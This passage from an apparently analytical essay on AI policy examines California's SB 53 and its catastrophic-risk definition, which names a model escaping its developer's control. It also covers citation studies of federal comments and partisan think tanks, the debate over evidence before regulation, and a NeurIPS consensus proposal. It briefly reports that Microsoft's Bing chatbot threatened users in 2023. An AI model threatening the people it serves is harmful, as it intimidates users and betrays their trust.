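Wiener also wrote the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The act covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious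 crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

| What the report favoured | What SB 53 contains |
|---|---|
| Companies publish how they manage risks | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days |
| Companies publish the results of tests before release | Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk by the time they release a model |
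| Independent outsiders assess risks, with legal protection | Large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part, but needn't use any; researchers get no new protection |
| Developers and users report harm | Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger; the public may also report |
| Whistleblowers have protection, perhaps including contractors | New protection for employees whose job is to handle critical risks |
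| Companies disclose their data sources and how people use their models | Neither |
| Officials can update the thresholds | A state department recommends changes each year, and the Legislature decides |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, concludes that the act adopts key elements of the report. The table supports this for disclosure, but much less for independent checking. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) complains that the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. The group advocates stronger rules, but the act's text supports its complaint, because no agency has a duty to inspect anything.

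SB 53 improves on the advice in one respect. Bommasani and colleagues noted that whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal acts, and that a company can break its own safety policy without breaking the law. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to breach its own framework, so an employee who reports such a breach is now reporting a violation of the law. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes its reasons.

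The act also bans one kind of overpromising by prohibiting developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt, including forecasts that prove wrong. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

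The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations may cause more trouble. Bommasani and colleagues reported that developers needed less and less computing to reach a given level of performance, and that some recent gains came from using more computing when a model runs instead of when it is trained. If these trends continue, a model could become dangerous without passing the threshold.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The state doesn't have to publish its first figures on incidents and whistleblower reports until 2027, so there will be little official evidence before then of how well the law works. A federal law could also override it. Congress rejected the Trump administration's proposal for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, in *Regulating AI*).

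### Did the report change the law or provide cover?

The wording of the act is the best evidence that the report mattered. One of the Legislature's findings repeats a principle from the report word for word, and several others paraphrase the report. The timing fits too. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* shows that the Senate passed SB 53 on 28 May 2025, three weeks before the final report. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB53* gives the bill's caption around that time as "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers" (CalCompute is a planned public computing cluster), whereas the act's final title refers to "large developers". The duties to publish frameworks and report incidents therefore seem to have entered the bill after the researchers had finished, although a caption may lag behind a bill's contents.

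However, most of the ideas were older than the report. SB 1047 was meant to make safety practices public, and companies had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks. The Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing them. California mostly made compulsory what the leading companies already did, much as the new wording that American cities kept was mostly for letters they already sent.

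Newsom's behaviour also suggests that he wanted political cover. In 2024 he objected to regulating models by size, but the law he later signed does so. The report had called size thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", which gave him a respectable reason to drop his objection. It had produced no evidence that small models were safe, and the Legislature conceded in the act that such models might need a separate law later.

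The Legislature hardly needed persuading, since it had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, by large majorities the year before. Only Newsom had blocked that bill, and he had chosen the researchers who led the report. He might have signed a lighter bill without their help. SB 53, unlike SB 1047, does not require companies to be able to shut down their models and places no duties on suppliers of computing power. But Wiener had already softened SB 1047 in August 2024 and Newsom still vetoed it, so concessions alone had not been enough.

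The law includes almost none of the independent checking of companies' claims that the report recommended, which helps to decide between the two explanations. If the evidence had driven the law, that checking should have survived, because the report used its historical cases mainly to argue for it. An analysis of the bill for the California Legislature credits the report for another provision, which let the attorney general update the law's scope. Legislators later replaced it with one that lets another department make suggestions. Most likely, the researchers helped to choose among existing ideas, favouring disclosure, and gave Newsom and Wiener a document that both could cite. In Carol Weiss's terms, the research served mostly to support a position, with some direct use.

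Migineishvili and colleagues found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published a report. The reports discussed benefits in more depth than risks and treated most risks briefly, and the risks they covered only partly matched those that researchers emphasise. The comparison used a catalogue drawn from academic writing, which reflects academics' own priorities, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the committees were wrong. It does show that convening a committee doesn't guarantee that officials will hear researchers' main concerns.

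### Who cites research to federal agencies

Federal agencies hear evidence on AI through a more open process. Before issuing a rule, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite written comments from anyone and consider them. Agencies also ask for comments when they are only gathering information. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected the comments from 40 dockets, the files for these proposals and requests, at ten agencies. They removed comments shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 of 13,698 comments. They then used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited. The model found between 81% and 90% of the citations that human readers had marked in a test sample, depending on the kind of citation.

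The researchers estimated how much each type of commenter cites in a comment of the same, typical length:

| Commenter | Sources cited | Research articles, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 | About 8 times as many |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times |
| Trade associations | 6.7 | About the same |
| Businesses | 4.0 | – |
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times |

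About 42% of citations to research articles were to preprints, papers that had not passed peer review when the commenter cited them. The share did not differ reliably between types of commenter once the researchers accounted for differences between organisations. Of the distinct preprints, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. AI develops faster than peer review can keep up, so an agency that refused to read preprints would miss much of the recent evidence. An agency that does use them has to judge their quality itself.

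More than half of the commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once. Thirty-eight organisations (13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations) made 55% of all self-citations. Among research articles, universities cited their own work most, in 40% of cases, compared with about 15% for businesses. However, 64% of the businesses' self-cited research was in preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities.

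Tran and colleagues looked for *information capture*, in which an industry gains control of regulators by supplying more technical material than anyone else can. They doubt that comments alone allow this, because businesses cite less of every kind of evidence than most other organisations do. They also note that companies have other routes to influence, such as lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress.

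This finding covers only citations, so it leaves out technical information that companies supply by describing their own unpublished tests in a comment. That kind of information is the hardest for a regulator to check. Tran and colleagues also excluded supplementary attachments, and they were less able to match authors to organisations for websites, the sources businesses cite most. They may therefore have missed many cases of companies citing themselves. They didn't measure whether any comment changed a rule.

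Heavy citation doesn't show that a commenter is an honest broker in Pielke's sense, because an advocate can cite twenty sources that all favour one option. Tran and colleagues suggest that it does show this for civil society groups, but they acknowledge that their data don't record which options a comment supports.

Tran and colleagues summarise a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court. An adviser whose comment is cited can therefore conclude little beyond the fact that officials read it. Tran and colleagues also review research finding that agencies do respond to comments and that businesses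 have more influence than others. A survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency found that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

### The parties' separate sciences

Congressional committees and think tanks divide along party lines in the research they cite. Only 5% of the papers they used were cited by both the Democratic and the Republican side, according to work by Alexander Furnas and others that Tran and colleagues cite. Some of this gap would arise without any bias, because two groups that each cite a small part of a very large literature will seldom pick the same papers. Even so, a researcher whose work reaches one party can't assume that the other has heard of it.

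Officials also receive much of their science second-hand. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, traced citations among about two million policy documents from 1998 to 2021. Government bodies cited 81,163 other policy documents, and 40% of those cited at least one scientific publication. These science-based documents came most often from think tanks, ahead of other government bodies. The rest usually came from other parts of government.

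Committees in both chambers of Congress drew more on left-leaning think tanks when Democrats were in control and on right-leaning ones when Republicans were. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning think tanks cited one another a little over twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. The division grew over the period, mainly because the left became more insular.

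Kim and colleagues also found that documents citing science, especially influential science, were less confined to one political camp. This is consistent with the 5% figure, because a report can attract readers from the other side even when the two sides cite different papers. But the finding is a correlation, and think tanks that want to reach both parties may choose to cite more science. The data also end before the recent debates on AI, so they describe the channel AI research now has to pass through, but not how it has fared there.

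Officials rarely deal with scientists as a single group. After a forecast fails, a committee can usually find other researchers to cite at a friendly think tank. This limits the loss of trust in advisers generally, but it also lets a party keep using a source whose claims have failed.

### How much evidence should come first?

SB 1047 also started an argument among researchers about what governments should do while the evidence is incomplete. In 2024 Bommasani, Li and fifteen others argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. They wanted more research on *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. The California report also asks policymakers to focus on marginal risk. SB 53 applies a version of this idea, since its definition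 of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in similar form.

Bommasani and colleagues, quoting an international scientific report led by Bengio, describe an "evidence dilemma" in deciding when to regulate AI. A premature rule may restrict a useful product and prevent no harm, and a law written around the wrong danger can be hard to repeal. But if AI improves suddenly, a government that waited for proof would have no time to prepare.

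Casper and colleagues argue that a demand for strong evidence is not neutral, because several factors affect what evidence exists. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of the causes. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, so a policy based on the available studies will neglect them. A clean record can also mislead, as the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights did before the tenth ended in an explosion.

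Casper and colleagues add that industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation, and they set Lofgren's letter beside a doctor's testimony about tobacco in 1965 and a climate sceptic's paper from 1990. The likeness is striking, but it doesn't show an intent to delay, because people who honestly think the evidence is weak use much the same words. Casper and colleagues have a stronger complaint about conflicts of interest. Five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 article, including Li, had ties to AI or data companies that the article did not disclose, and readers needed to know this to judge its advice.

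Their main proposal distinguishes two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. *Process* regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, because a mistaken ban is harmful. It is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule produces the missing evidence and a mistake mostly creates unnecessary paperwork. On this view, a crude threshold such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations is tolerable for deciding who must file a report, but much less so for deciding which products to prohibit.

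Casper and colleagues list fifteen process rules. In February 2025 they credited the United States with one, a government institute for AI safety, and the European Union with nine. SB 53, passed seven months later, contains about six. It requires basic information about models, risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, descriptions of security measures, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It partly meets two others, on outside assessment and public access to documents.

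By then the two camps agreed on a good deal. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues recommended several of the same measures because the evidence was thin. Casper and colleagues play down the costs of process rules. Bommasani and colleagues note that a federal system for reporting cyberattacks may cost the government billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be larger. They also warn that people often fail to file reports even when the law requires it.

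The bigger weakness is that producing evidence doesn't make a government use it, as Rao's study of cash transfers showed. SB 53 will give California incident reports and risk summaries, but it doesn't specify what the state will do if they are alarming. Officials could decide in advance which findings would lead to which rules. That would also make it harder for anyone to keep asking for more evidence once those findings arrived.

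### Consensus from a conference

A governor who receives contradictory letters from famous scientists needs a way to learn what the field as a whole thinks. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew over 16,000 people in 2024, should provide one. He argues that AI has many ways to generate evidence and at least one good way to summarise it, the international report led by Bengio, but no established way for researchers to work out what they agree on.

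His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which works roughly as follows:

1. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a panel chooses among them for expertise and for a balance of regions and disciplines.
2. The experts discuss the evidence over many meetings and do not vote. Where they can't agree, they say so, using fixed terms that correspond to stated ranges of probability.
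3. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

He suggests that NeurIPS start with trials that need fewer resources, such as a standing working group, a special track for papers, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after. These would first cover which tests of AI models deserve trust and how to set thresholds like the one in SB 53, two technical questions on which laws already depend.

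Bommasani expects colleagues to object that policy isn't NeurIPS's business and that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure the present. He concedes a more serious difficulty, that seeking agreement has led the IPCC to play down extreme outcomes. AI researchers are most divided about these outcomes, and officials most need advice on them. NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from AI companies. He thinks it could manage this as it manages reviewers' conflicts of interest, but a statement on regulation would matter far more to those companies than whether any single paper is accepted.

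A joint statement could also spread the damage from a mistake to more researchers. If one body speaks for all AI researchers and its forecast fails, officials have few independent researchers left to consult. Bommasani's choice to start with tests and thresholds reduces this risk, because advice on those subjects doesn't require predicting when a machine will arrive.
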